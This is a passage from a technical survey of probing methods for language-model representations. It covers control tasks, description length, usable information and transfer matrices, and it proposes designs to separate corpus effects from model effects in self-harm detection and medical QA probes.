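A model with random weights mixes the token vectors without destroying them, so a probe can still recover which words a text contains. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), probes reached 96.3% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging with an untrained network on top of ELMo's word representations, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% with ELMo's two trained layers. Aghazadeh and colleagues found that pretraining added almost nothing to the probe's score on one metaphor dataset. When a trained model has only a small lead over an untrained one, it can mean that the model learned little about the property or that word identity is nearly enough to predict the corpus's labels.

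Shuffling the labels removes every link between texts and labels, including those from surface cues, so it tests the procedure rather than the corpus. An AUC well above 0.5 indicates a fault such as choosing the best layer on the test folds, which gave Mishra and colleagues AUCs as high as 0.62 with shuffled labels.

A control can shuffle labels only among examples that share a suspected cue, which leaves the cue as predictive as before. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so position partly predicts success. One control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat these controls by an average AUC of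 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

The same design works for keywords. Shuffling the labels separately among posts with the word and posts without it leaves the word as predictive as before. With the invented frequencies for "suicidal", the best possible control probe would have an AUC of 0.775, so a real probe with an AUC of 0.80 would be only 0.025 better. With few training posts, the control probe would probably score below 0.775, and the difference between the probes would overstate what the real probe has learned beyond the keyword.

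### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang were concerned with a different problem, which is that a powerful probe may learn a task by itself from whatever vectors it receives. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag and labels every occurrence of the word with it. For example, "run" might be an adjective everywhere, whatever the sentence. Nothing in the language supports these tags, so a probe can only memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the difference

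$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's slightly higher accuracy was therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

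Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe's accuracy of 96.6% was lower than on the first layer, but its selectivity of 31.4 was higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identities are easier to read from the first layer and that this helps the probe on both the real task and the control task.

Researchers still use the method. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, randomly assigns a part of speech to each word. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike natural language because the best way to solve them is pure memorisation. A word like "love" always has the same tag in a control task, although it can be a noun or a verb in real text. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that probes with prompts scored 74.48% on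 random tags, making it the least selective method compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random tags measure only the probe. A representation that makes word identity easy to read also makes the control task easier, so low selectivity may be partly due to the model.

A probe can have high selectivity because it detects a keyword, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, goes too far when it says that high selectivity indicates a representation that "genuinely encodes the target property". Suppose every positive example contains "suicidal" and no negative example does. A probe that detects only this word gets a perfect score on the real labels. It does badly on random labels, which have no connection to the word, so its selectivity is high. A control task also doesn't reveal label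 errors, easy negatives or source style if they make the real labels easier to predict.

Control tasks need adapting for whole posts. A post usually occurs only once, so a random label for each post can't be learned from other posts, and the control AUC is about 0.5 for any probe. Selectivity is then the AUC on the real labels minus 0.5. A more useful control assigns random labels to something that recurs, such as the author or the search keyword that retrieved the post. This would measure how easily a probe can identify authors or keywords, but not whether authors or keywords predict the real label.

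### Description length

Accuracy measures how well a probe does after training, but not how hard the task was to learn. Voita and Titov instead propose counting the bits needed to send the labels from one person to another when both have the activations but only the sender has the labels. A good probe lets the sender compress the labels, because a label to which the probe assigns probability $P$ takes $-\log_2 P$ bits to send.

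In the online version, she sends the first $t_1$ labels without compression. Both people train a probe on these, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until the last label, number $t_S = n$. With $K$ classes, the total is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. The table shows two invented corpora of 400 posts each, with two classes.

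| Posts in block | Bits per label, corpus A | Bits per label, corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total bits | 250 | 290 |

The final probes are equally good, but corpus B has a longer code because its regularity takes more examples to learn. Without compression, each corpus would need 400 bits.

A variational version charges for the probe directly. If $\alpha$ is a prior distribution over the probe's weights and $\beta$ the distribution after training,

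$$L = \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i)$$

The first term, a measure of how far training moved the weights from the prior, is the cost of sending the probe.

Code length and accuracy differ most clearly on ELMo's embedding layer. Probes there were more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the online code was longer for the random tags (302 kilobits against 173). Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The variational method also prunes unneeded units, and it left 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for real tags but 214 and 137 for random ones.

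Ray Choudhury and Kalra argue that this machinery may be unnecessary on large datasets, since accuracy alone separates trained from random models once the memorisable items are removed. They also argue on theoretical grounds that the description length of a simple probe depends on its number of parameters and the number of examples, not on which encoder produced the vectors. However, the description length of the labels given the probe does depend on the encoder, so the total can still distinguish a trained model from a random one.

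Description length corrects for probes that succeed because they are large or have a lot of training data, but it doesn't correct for surface cues. A keyword is about the simplest regularity a corpus can contain, so it shortens the code and makes the representation look better. Duplicate examples also shorten the code. Label errors lengthen it, and if 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the code averages at least 0.47 bits per label even with a perfect probe. A probe trained on a few hundred posts with a thousand coordinates may also be overconfident, and one wrong prediction made with 99% confidence adds 6.6 bits.

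### Usable information

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, use a related quantity to compare datasets. If someone encrypts a text, it still contains the same information about its label in Shannon's sense, but a classifier can no longer use it. Usable information is what a family $\mathcal{V}$ of classifiers can extract:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

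The first term is the average number of bits per label for the best member of the family without the text, and the second is the average with it. For a single text $x$ with label $y$,

$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

where $g$ never sees the text and $g'$ does. In a balanced corpus, $g$ gives each label a probability of 0.5, which costs 1 bit. If $g'$ gives a post's label a probability of 0.9, the post has 0.85 bits of usable information. If $g'$ gives it only 0.2, the value is −1.32, and the post is either hard or mislabelled. In the grammaticality corpus CoLA, one of the lowest values (−3.5) belonged to "Cynthia chewed", which has the label "ungrammatical". Ethayarajh and colleagues consider that label a mistake.

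Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned whole models such as BERT, but $\mathcal{V}$ can also be the set of logistic probes on one layer. The values are in bits, which makes them easier to compare than accuracies across datasets with different numbers of classes. A high value doesn't show whether the classifier uses the concept or a cue, so they recalculate it after removing part of the text.

On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the second sentence alone carried about half as much usable information as the pair. The intended task requires both sentences, so the wording of the second must predict many of the labels by itself. Shuffling the words of both sentences barely reduced the usable information. In a hate-speech dataset, BERT could use 0.724 bits of information from the full posts and 0.490 bits, about two thirds as much, when everything except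 50 potentially offensive words was removed.

This is the most direct of the three methods for finding surface cues, but it only finds cues that someone thinks to isolate. It also doesn't determine why one corpus has more usable information than another, because cleaner labels, easier negatives and stronger keywords all raise the value. The estimate is unreliable when the corpus is small.

### When the words carry the concept

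Some of what a word-count classifier detects is part of the concept itself. Someone who writes "I feel suicidal" discloses it through that word, and a model that represents the meaning of "suicidal" represents part of the concept. Slurs are likewise part of what makes some posts hateful. If a probe has an AUC of 0.90 and word counts have 0.85, the 0.05 difference doesn't measure the model's contribution, because the model may rank many of the same pairs correctly by detecting distress from the whole post. Subtracting the baseline removes this shared signal, and the result can even be negative, as it is for the ambiguity probes.

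Conditional usable information avoids negative values (apart from estimation error). It compares a classifier that has only a baseline $B$, such as the words, with one that has $B$ and the activations $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B \cup \{X\})$$

Ethayarajh and colleagues used this to test whether the 50 offensive words merely convey negative sentiment. The words added 0.482 bits beyond a sentiment score, almost all of their 0.490-bit total. For a probe, a low conditional value would mean only that the activations add little information beyond the words, not that the model fails to represent the concept.

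Another approach leaves the words in place and changes which pairs count. With "suicidal" in 60% of positives and 5% of controls, 57% of the pairs have the word only in the positive and 2% only in the control. In the remaining 41%, both posts have it or neither does. Suppose a probe ranks the post with the word higher whenever only one has it, and has an AUC of 0.60 on the matched pairs. Its overall AUC is

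$$0.57 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 0 + 0.41 \times 0.60 = 0.82$$

The overall AUC is enough to support the claim that the activations carry information about crisis vocabulary. For the claim that the model distinguishes disclosures from other uses of "suicidal", the relevant figure is the matched AUC of 0.60. However, with 200 posts per class, only ten controls would contain the word, so a researcher would need to collect more such controls.

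### Is a successful linear probe evidence of a linear representation?

Even with correct labels and no surface cues, a high probe score may be weaker evidence about a representation than it seems. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tested this on vision models, not language models. They point out that a linear probe can succeed on two very different representations. In one, the probed factors account for most of the variation in the activations. In the other, the model produces so many varied features that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property from them, even if the features are random.

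To tell these apart, they also run the prediction backwards, from the factors $z$ to the activations $f$, and measure the share of the activations' variance that the factors explain:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - Wz - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - \mathbb{E}f\rVert^2}$$

In a simulation with two factors and 1,024 features, forward prediction was almost perfect for both a trained and a random network. The reverse value was 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights and about 0.2 for the random one.

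Their main test used 20,000 generated images in two drawing styles, with 12 known coordinates for the positions of people and animals. A linear probe on DINOv3-B/16, a model trained on images without labels, predicted the positions with an $R^2$ of 0.88. The same architecture with random weights reached only 0.33, but this rose to 0.66 when the probe's penalty was chosen by cross-validation. A fixed penalty can therefore make a random-weight baseline look much too weak. When the positions were used to predict activations instead, they explained 18% of the variance in the pretrained model and 2% in the random one. For one drawing style, any 12 factors could have linearly explained at most 61% of the variance, and the positions explained about a third of that in the pretrained model.

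Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretraining adds real structure, but that forward prediction alone is not evidence that the probed factors dominate the representation. Across three DINOv3 models, forward $R^2$ rose from 0.855 in the smallest to 0.914 in the largest, while reverse $R^2$ fell from 0.257 to 0.169.

They say the same tests apply to language models once the factors are specified. For a single label such as self-harm, a low reverse value would be unsurprising, because a language model has to represent many other things, and a concept can be useful to the model while accounting for little of the variance. A high value wouldn't rule out a dataset artefact, because a difference in source style between positives and controls can raise both the reverse value and the probe's AUC.

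## Separating the corpus from the model

The self-harm study produced eight AUCs, one for each of four models on each of two corpora. A two-way breakdown splits the differences among them into a part associated with the corpus, a part associated with the model, and an interaction, which is large when the gap between the corpora varies from model to model.

### A two-way breakdown of eight AUCs

| Model | X-Sensitive | SH-Detection | Mean | Gap |
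|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.703 | 0.923 | 0.813 | 0.220 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.808 | 0.952 | 0.880 | 0.144 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.804 | 0.972 | 0.888 | 0.168 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.817 | 0.969 | 0.893 | 0.152 |
| Mean | 0.783 | 0.954 | 0.8685 | 0.171 |

The breakdown uses squared distances from the overall mean of 0.8685. Both corpus means are 0.0855 away from it, and each stands for four AUCs, so the corpus part is

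$$8 \times 0.0855^2 = 0.0585$$

Qwen's mean is 0.0555 below the overall mean, and the other models' means are 0.0115, 0.0195 and 0.0245 above it. Each stands for two AUCs, so the model part is

$$2 \times (0.0555^2 + 0.0115^2 + 0.0195^2 + 0.0245^2) = 0.0084$$

The squared distances of the eight AUCs from their mean add up to 0.0686, which leaves 0.0017 for the interaction. About 85% of the variation is associated with the corpus, 12% with the model and 3% with the interaction. Sampling noise alone could produce up to half of the interaction.

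Because AUC compresses differences near 1, the calculation should also be done with logits, $\ln(A/(1-A))$, which changes the shares to 87%, 11% and 2%. The choice of scale matters more for which model has the largest gap. Qwen has the largest gap in AUC, but Llama 3.2-3B has the largest in logits, so Qwen's gap is not good evidence that the change of corpus affected it most.

These shares are calculated from only eight numbers and would change with the choice of models. Qwen accounts for nearly all the variation between models, and without it the corpus share would be 99% instead of 85%. The corpus share combines the effects of labels, controls, sample size, figurative language and surface cues, which all differed between the two corpora, so the breakdown can't show how much each contributed.

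### Designs that change one thing

To isolate the effect of labels, a researcher can keep the texts and change only the annotation rule. For X-Sensitive, this means labelling the same tweets once by the published rule and once by majority vote. The activations stay the same, so only the probe needs refitting. Pairing each set of training labels with each set of test labels gives four AUCs. If the AUC depends mainly on the test labels, the probe ranked the tweets similarly each time, and the test labels changed how many pairs counted as correctly ranked. If it depends mainly on the training labels, they changed what the probe learned. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) isolates the effect of training labels in image models by corrupting a share of them and scoring the probe on clean test labels.

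The design also works across corpora. Annotators could label both sets of posts by answering one narrow question, such as whether the writer is disclosing self-harm. If the gap shrinks, the original difference in labelling caused part of it. An easier check is to compare the labels on posts that occur in both corpora. *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (2026), an audit of infant-cry datasets, looks for identical audio clips that have different labels in different corpora. Such conflicts can come from re-annotation or from translating one set of labels into another, so they show how much the conventions differ, not which corpus is right.

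To isolate the effect of the controls, one can keep the positives the same and swap the controls. Pairing X-Sensitive's positives with SH-Detection's controls is risky because a probe may score well by telling the sources apart. If positives and controls from one source differ by one standard deviation, a probe can reach an AUC of 0.76. If the sources also differ by two standard deviations on an independent coordinate, a probe on the mixed pairing can reach 0.94. Training a probe to separate one corpus's controls from the other's measures this risk.

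Changing the controls within X-Sensitive avoids the problem. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros used only tweets without any sensitive label as controls, but about 3,700 other tweets have a sensitive label and no self-harm label. Drawing controls from all tweets without the self-harm label would match the rule for SH-Detection and keep the platform and annotators the same.

Sample size is the easiest factor to equalise, because it only requires drawing 400 posts from SH-Detection. Equalising figurative language requires tagging each post as figurative or literal, then computing what each corpus would score with the same mix of the two. The values in the table are invented.

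| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on literal positives | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| AUC on figurative positives | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Figurative share | 40% | 5% |
| Overall AUC | 0.80 | 0.96 |

If only 5% of A's positives were figurative, its AUC would be 0.89, so the mix would account for 0.09 of the 0.16 gap. If 40% of B's positives were figurative, its AUC would fall to 0.90, and the mix would account for only 0.06. The two estimates differ because figurative posts lower the AUC of A's probe more than that of B's. A study should report both estimates.

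### Reading a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix contains the scores of probes trained on each corpus and tested on every corpus, with the same model and procedure throughout. Its diagonal holds the usual scores, from probes trained and tested on the same corpus.

*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves a simple result about the other cells, using the example of a probe that distinguishes squares from circles. A probe trained on red shapes works on blue ones exactly to the extent that the difference between squares and circles points in the same direction for both colours. For two corpora, let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the differences between the class means, and

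$$\alpha = \frac{u_A \cdot u_B}{\lVert u_A\rVert\,\lVert u_B\rVert}$$

If scores are normal and activations vary equally in every direction, a difference-of-means probe trained on A and tested on B has

$$\text{AUC}_{A \to B} = \Phi\left(\alpha\, d_B/\sqrt2\right)$$

where $d_B$ is the separation of B's classes along B's own direction. With $d_B = 2$, the AUC is 0.92 when the directions coincide, 0.76 when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 0.50 when they are at right angles. When $\alpha$ is negative, the probe ranks most pairs in the wrong order.

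A transferred score therefore depends on both what the probe has learned and how separable the target corpus is, so it should be compared with the target's diagonal score. The table shows four patterns with invented AUCs, where "A→B" means training on A and testing on B.

| A→A | A→B | B→A | B→B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 | A has faulty test labels or harder texts |
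| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | A's training set is too small or too noisy |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.95 | The probe trained on B relies on a cue that is missing from A |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.95 | The labels mean different things, or both probes rely on local cues |

When a probe trained on A does well on B but poorly on A itself, either A's test labels are wrong or its texts are harder to rank. Cleanly relabelling a random 50 posts from each class of A is enough to distinguish these explanations, since the standard error would be below 0.05. By the label-error formula, a true AUC of 0.95 would appear as 0.80 if $a+b$ were 0.33, so correcting the labels would raise the score to 0.95. If the texts are harder to rank, the score would stay at 0.80.

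B could also be very easy, for example because the word "suicide" occurs in most of its positives. Filling in the same matrix for a word-count classifier would reveal this. If a word-count classifier trained on A also does well on B, the probe's good transfer isn't evidence that it learned more than vocabulary.

*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a post on an older model, Llama-2-13B-chat, trained about 1,500 probes on 18 datasets to separate true statements from false ones, then tested each probe on every dataset. In the middle and late layers, 36% of the probes reached more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the target dataset. The datasets came from three earlier papers, each with its own style of prompt, and clustered by paper in the transfer matrix, which suggests that the probes partly learned the prompt format.

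The ratio of accuracies overstates how much a probe recovers, because random guessing already gets 50%. On a dataset where the best probe gets 60%, random guessing gets 83% of the best probe's accuracy. For AUC, it is better to subtract 0.5 from both scores before dividing. In the last row of the table of patterns, the probe trained on A then recovers 11% of B's score above chance, whereas the plain ratio would be 58%.

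How well a probe transfers can also depend on the corpus it was trained on. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports probes that predict how many tokens a model has yet to write. When tested on other datasets, probes trained on natural language beat a simple baseline in 29 of 44 cases, but probes trained on synthetic counting tasks did so in only 2 of 28. A probe trained on a narrow corpus may learn a rule that works only on that corpus.

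Good transfer in both directions is stronger evidence, though not conclusive. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports such transfer between GSM8K (school mathematics) and OlympiadBench (competition problems) for probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly. The paper infers that the probe doesn't rely on cues specific to one dataset. This inference is reasonable, but both datasets contain mathematics problems and could share a cue, such as long solutions being wrong more often.

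A matrix for each model also shows whether the models rank similarly across corpora. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), the rankings of 15 image models on one dataset correlated only moderately with their rankings on another, with a median correlation of 0.45 for linear probes and 0.65 for a nearest-neighbour classifier. The self-harm models' rankings on the two corpora correlate at 0.4, but with four models that is almost no evidence either way.

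### Medical questions in four styles

Mishra and colleagues designed their medical study to change one factor at a time. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a US licensing exam, each with a correct and a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every question and answer in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's own words, clinical shorthand and internet slang. They trained probes on 400 of the questions in textbook style and tested them on the other 100 in all four styles. The mean AUC over four models was 0.775 for textbook prose, 0.728 for patients' wording, 0.696 for slang and 0.631 for clinical shorthand.

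To test the effect of medical specialty, the researchers kept the textbook style, trained probes on questions from seven specialties and tested them on eight others. To test the effect of the corpus, they tested the MedQA probes on MMLU-medical, a set of exam questions in the same four-option format, and on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian entrance exams.

| Change | Mean drop in AUC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
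| Style, with the best layer for each style | 0.10 |
| Style, with the layer chosen on textbook questions | 0.16 |
| Corpus, to MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Corpus, to MedMCQA | 0.21 |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that the probes are largely robust to style and specialty but not to corpus. The contrast between style and corpus is less clear than it appears from their main figures, because they chose the layers differently. They report a drop in probe score of 0.10 for style using the best layer for each style, but they measure the corpus drops using the layer chosen on textbook questions. When the layer is chosen the same way for style, the drop is 0.16, which is larger than the drop from switching to MMLU-medical.

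They also tested whether the format of MedMCQA's questions caused the larger loss. Sonnet expanded 100 of the terse questions into patient stories like MedQA's, from an average of 14 words to 58, and left the answers unchanged. The AUC was 0.559 for the expanded questions and 0.561 for the originals, so the format made little or no difference. By elimination, they attribute the loss to how the exam's items were written, and most plausibly to how tempting the wrong answers are.

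Another of their results doesn't fit that explanation well. When Sonnet rewrote the answers too, the MedQA probe's AUC on the same 100 items rose to 0.727. The rewriting was supposed to preserve the content of the wrong answers, so they should have been as tempting as before. The wording of the answers evidently matters a lot.

Length may be part of the explanation. Sonnet tended to write longer correct answers than wrong ones, and word count alone had an AUC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten texts but only 0.52 on the original MedMCQA. A probe trained and tested on MedQA's original answers reached 0.653, which shows that the signal isn't only length. But the main probe also scored 0.653 on MMLU-medical, where the answers apparently weren't rewritten. If the original answers are the right baseline, the loss on MMLU-medical disappears and the loss on MedMCQA shrinks to about 0.09, though the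 comparison is rough because the two probes had different training texts. Mishra and colleagues say that length doesn't affect any of their comparisons because the same procedure produced all the inputs, but that procedure didn't produce the original MedMCQA items.

Even so, this is the best design for a self-harm study to follow. A language model could rewrite SH-Detection's posts in the style of X-Sensitive's tweets, and the same probe could then score both versions. Someone would have to check that the rewritten posts still fit their labels. Sonnet silently corrected wrong medical answers until the prompt included an example that kept one wrong, and a model could also soften a disclosure of self-harm. The model should also rewrite the posts in their original style, and the probe should score that version instead of the untouched posts, so that traces of rewriting appear in both versions.

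### When a corpus effect is a fact about the model

A probe that transfers poorly to difficult texts may only have learned the wrong direction. To test the representation itself, researchers can train and test a new probe on those texts. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this for truth probes on ten models from four families in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order, negation and translation, then trained new probes on each altered version. They used perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, to estimate how much each version differed from the pretraining data.

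The probes for Llama 3.1 8B had AUCs of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form. The AUC generally fell as perplexity rose, for every dataset and for linear probes, nonlinear probes and the models' own true-or-false answers. It fell about as fast on questions that the model could answer correctly in their original form. Haller and colleagues call their slopes standardised but report values as low as −1.76. A fully standardised slope with one predictor can't be below −1, so the rates of decline are hard to compare.

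Two kinds of alteration didn't follow the pattern. Translation into French or Spanish sharply lowered AUC without raising perplexity, and negation affected neither AUC nor perplexity. Earlier researchers had found that truth probes fail on negated statements, but those probes had not been trained on negation. Haller and colleagues conclude that the failure came from the trained probe, not the representation. Mishra and colleagues similarly found that their probes rejected correct answers containing "not", which a better mix of training texts might fix.

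If a model separates true from false statements less well when the wording is unfamiliar, a low probe score on a corpus of such statements partly reflects the model. Some of the drop could still come from label errors, since a typo can change a name or a number and a bad translation can make a true statement false. People would have to judge whether the altered statements are true to find out how often this happened.

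For the self-harm corpora, a researcher can compute the perplexity of every post and, within each corpus, compare the AUC for posts with familiar wording (low perplexity) and unfamiliar wording (high perplexity). If X-Sensitive contains more slang and the AUC falls as perplexity rises in both corpora, part of the gap between them comes from a limit of the models.

If changing the corpus affects probe scores much more for some models than for others, that also suggests the models are part of the cause. Mishra and colleagues tested their probes on 84 medical questions patients had posted on Reddit. Compared with textbook questions, AUC fell by 0.10 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.12 for Llama 3 8B, but by 0.16 and 0.19 for two smaller Gemma models. Wrong labels or a small test set should affect all four models in roughly the same way, so the smaller models may handle such posts less well. With only 84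 questions, though, the difference between 0.12 and 0.16 could easily be noise.

### Is Gemma a special case?

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros found that Gemma had a high probe AUC but the lowest Cohen's *d* on both corpora. They attribute this to the model rather than to a dataset artefact. The normal-curve conversion turns each *d* into the AUC expected along the difference-of-means direction.

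| Model | X-Sensitive: *d* | Implied AUC | Probe AUC | SH-Detection: *d* | Implied AUC | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 2.03 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 1.26 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2.06 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 1.14 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 2.08 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

For Gemma, the implied and actual AUCs differ by 0.13 on X-Sensitive and 0.17 on SH-Detection. For the other three models, they differ by at most 0.05. Gemma's large gap on both corpora supports the claim that the cause lies outside them, because a quirk of one corpus is unlikely to recur in another. The measurement could still be the cause, since both experiments used the same procedure.

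Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros didn't normalise the activations, which is probably a problem for Gemma. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that in Gemma models, single coordinates with very large values dominate the directions extracted for negation. In Qwen and Llama models, the largest coordinate accounts for at most 3.8% of a direction.

Such a coordinate can lower *d*. Suppose the class means differ by 2 on one coordinate, which has a standard deviation of 1, and by 30 on another, which has a standard deviation of 100. The difference of means points almost entirely along the second coordinate, which is mostly noise, so *d* is only 0.30. A probe that weights both coordinates well can reach an AUC of 0.92. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros suggest that Gemma's self-harm signal is spread over many dimensions, but in this example nearly all the signal is in one.

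They also don't mention computing *d* on held-out texts, so their *d* values are probably too high for every model. The excess is smaller when one coordinate dominates, because the direction then has fewer ways to fit noise. If the noise had 20 effective dimensions in Qwen and one in Gemma, correcting for this bias would reduce the difference between their *d* values on X-Sensitive from 0.24 to about 0.14. The difference of 0.85 on SH-Detection would hardly change, so the bias can't be the main explanation.

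The test is to scale every coordinate to unit variance on the training folds and recompute *d* on the test folds. If Gemma's *d* rises to the level of the other models', the cause is the scale of its activations. The difference would then come from Gemma, but not from how it represents self-harm.

### Probe scores and behaviour

Researchers can also check a corpus effect against the models' behaviour, measured without a probe. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether probe scores predict behaviour in 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover the grammatical structure of sentences. They measured behaviour on the BLiMP sentence pairs by counting how often a model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

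None of the three probe scores significantly predicted overall accuracy on BLiMP, and the best explained about 5% of the variation between models. Among 13 grammatical phenomena, the only significant relation was for agreement between pronouns such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to. A control probe, trained to recover word similarities rather than grammar, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, so an isolated correlation is weak evidence of a real relation.

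The models' overall accuracies differed by less than 0.1, which makes any relation to probe scores harder to detect. The result means that a higher probe score is not enough to conclude that one model will behave better than another, but it doesn't show that models make no use of grammatical structure.

A researcher can ask each model whether a post discloses self-harm and compute an AUC from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This score needs no training set, so training-label errors, the number of training posts and cues learned from the corpus can't affect it. If the gap between the corpora is still about 0.17, the cause is probably in the test texts or their labels. If the gap is much smaller, the training of the probes is the more likely cause.

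### A protocol, cheapest step first

The first four steps need no new annotation. A researcher can stop when the remaining gap is within its margin of error.

1. Draw equal numbers of posts from both corpora many times. Scale the activations and choose the layer within the training folds. This removes differences in sample size and most of the effect of activation scale.
2. Run word-count and length baselines on the same folds, to see how much of the gap they reproduce.
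3. Fill in the transfer matrix for the probes and for the word-count classifier, with each layer chosen on the training corpus.
4. Rebuild X-Sensitive's labels under a majority vote. Separately, redraw its controls from all tweets without the self-harm label.
5. Ask the models directly, and compare the gap in their answers with the gap in the probe scores.
6. Have two people tag the 1,000 posts for figurative language and kind of control, without seeing any scores. At 20 seconds a post, this takes each of them under six hours. Then compute the AUC for each kind and recompute both corpora's scores with a common mix.
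7. Relabel a random 50 positives and 50 controls from each corpus by one narrow question. With five coders per post, at 20 seconds an answer and $12 an hour, this costs about $67 before platform fees.
8. Rewrite posts from each corpus in the style of the other, have people check that the labels still hold, and score the original-style and new-style versions with the same probe.
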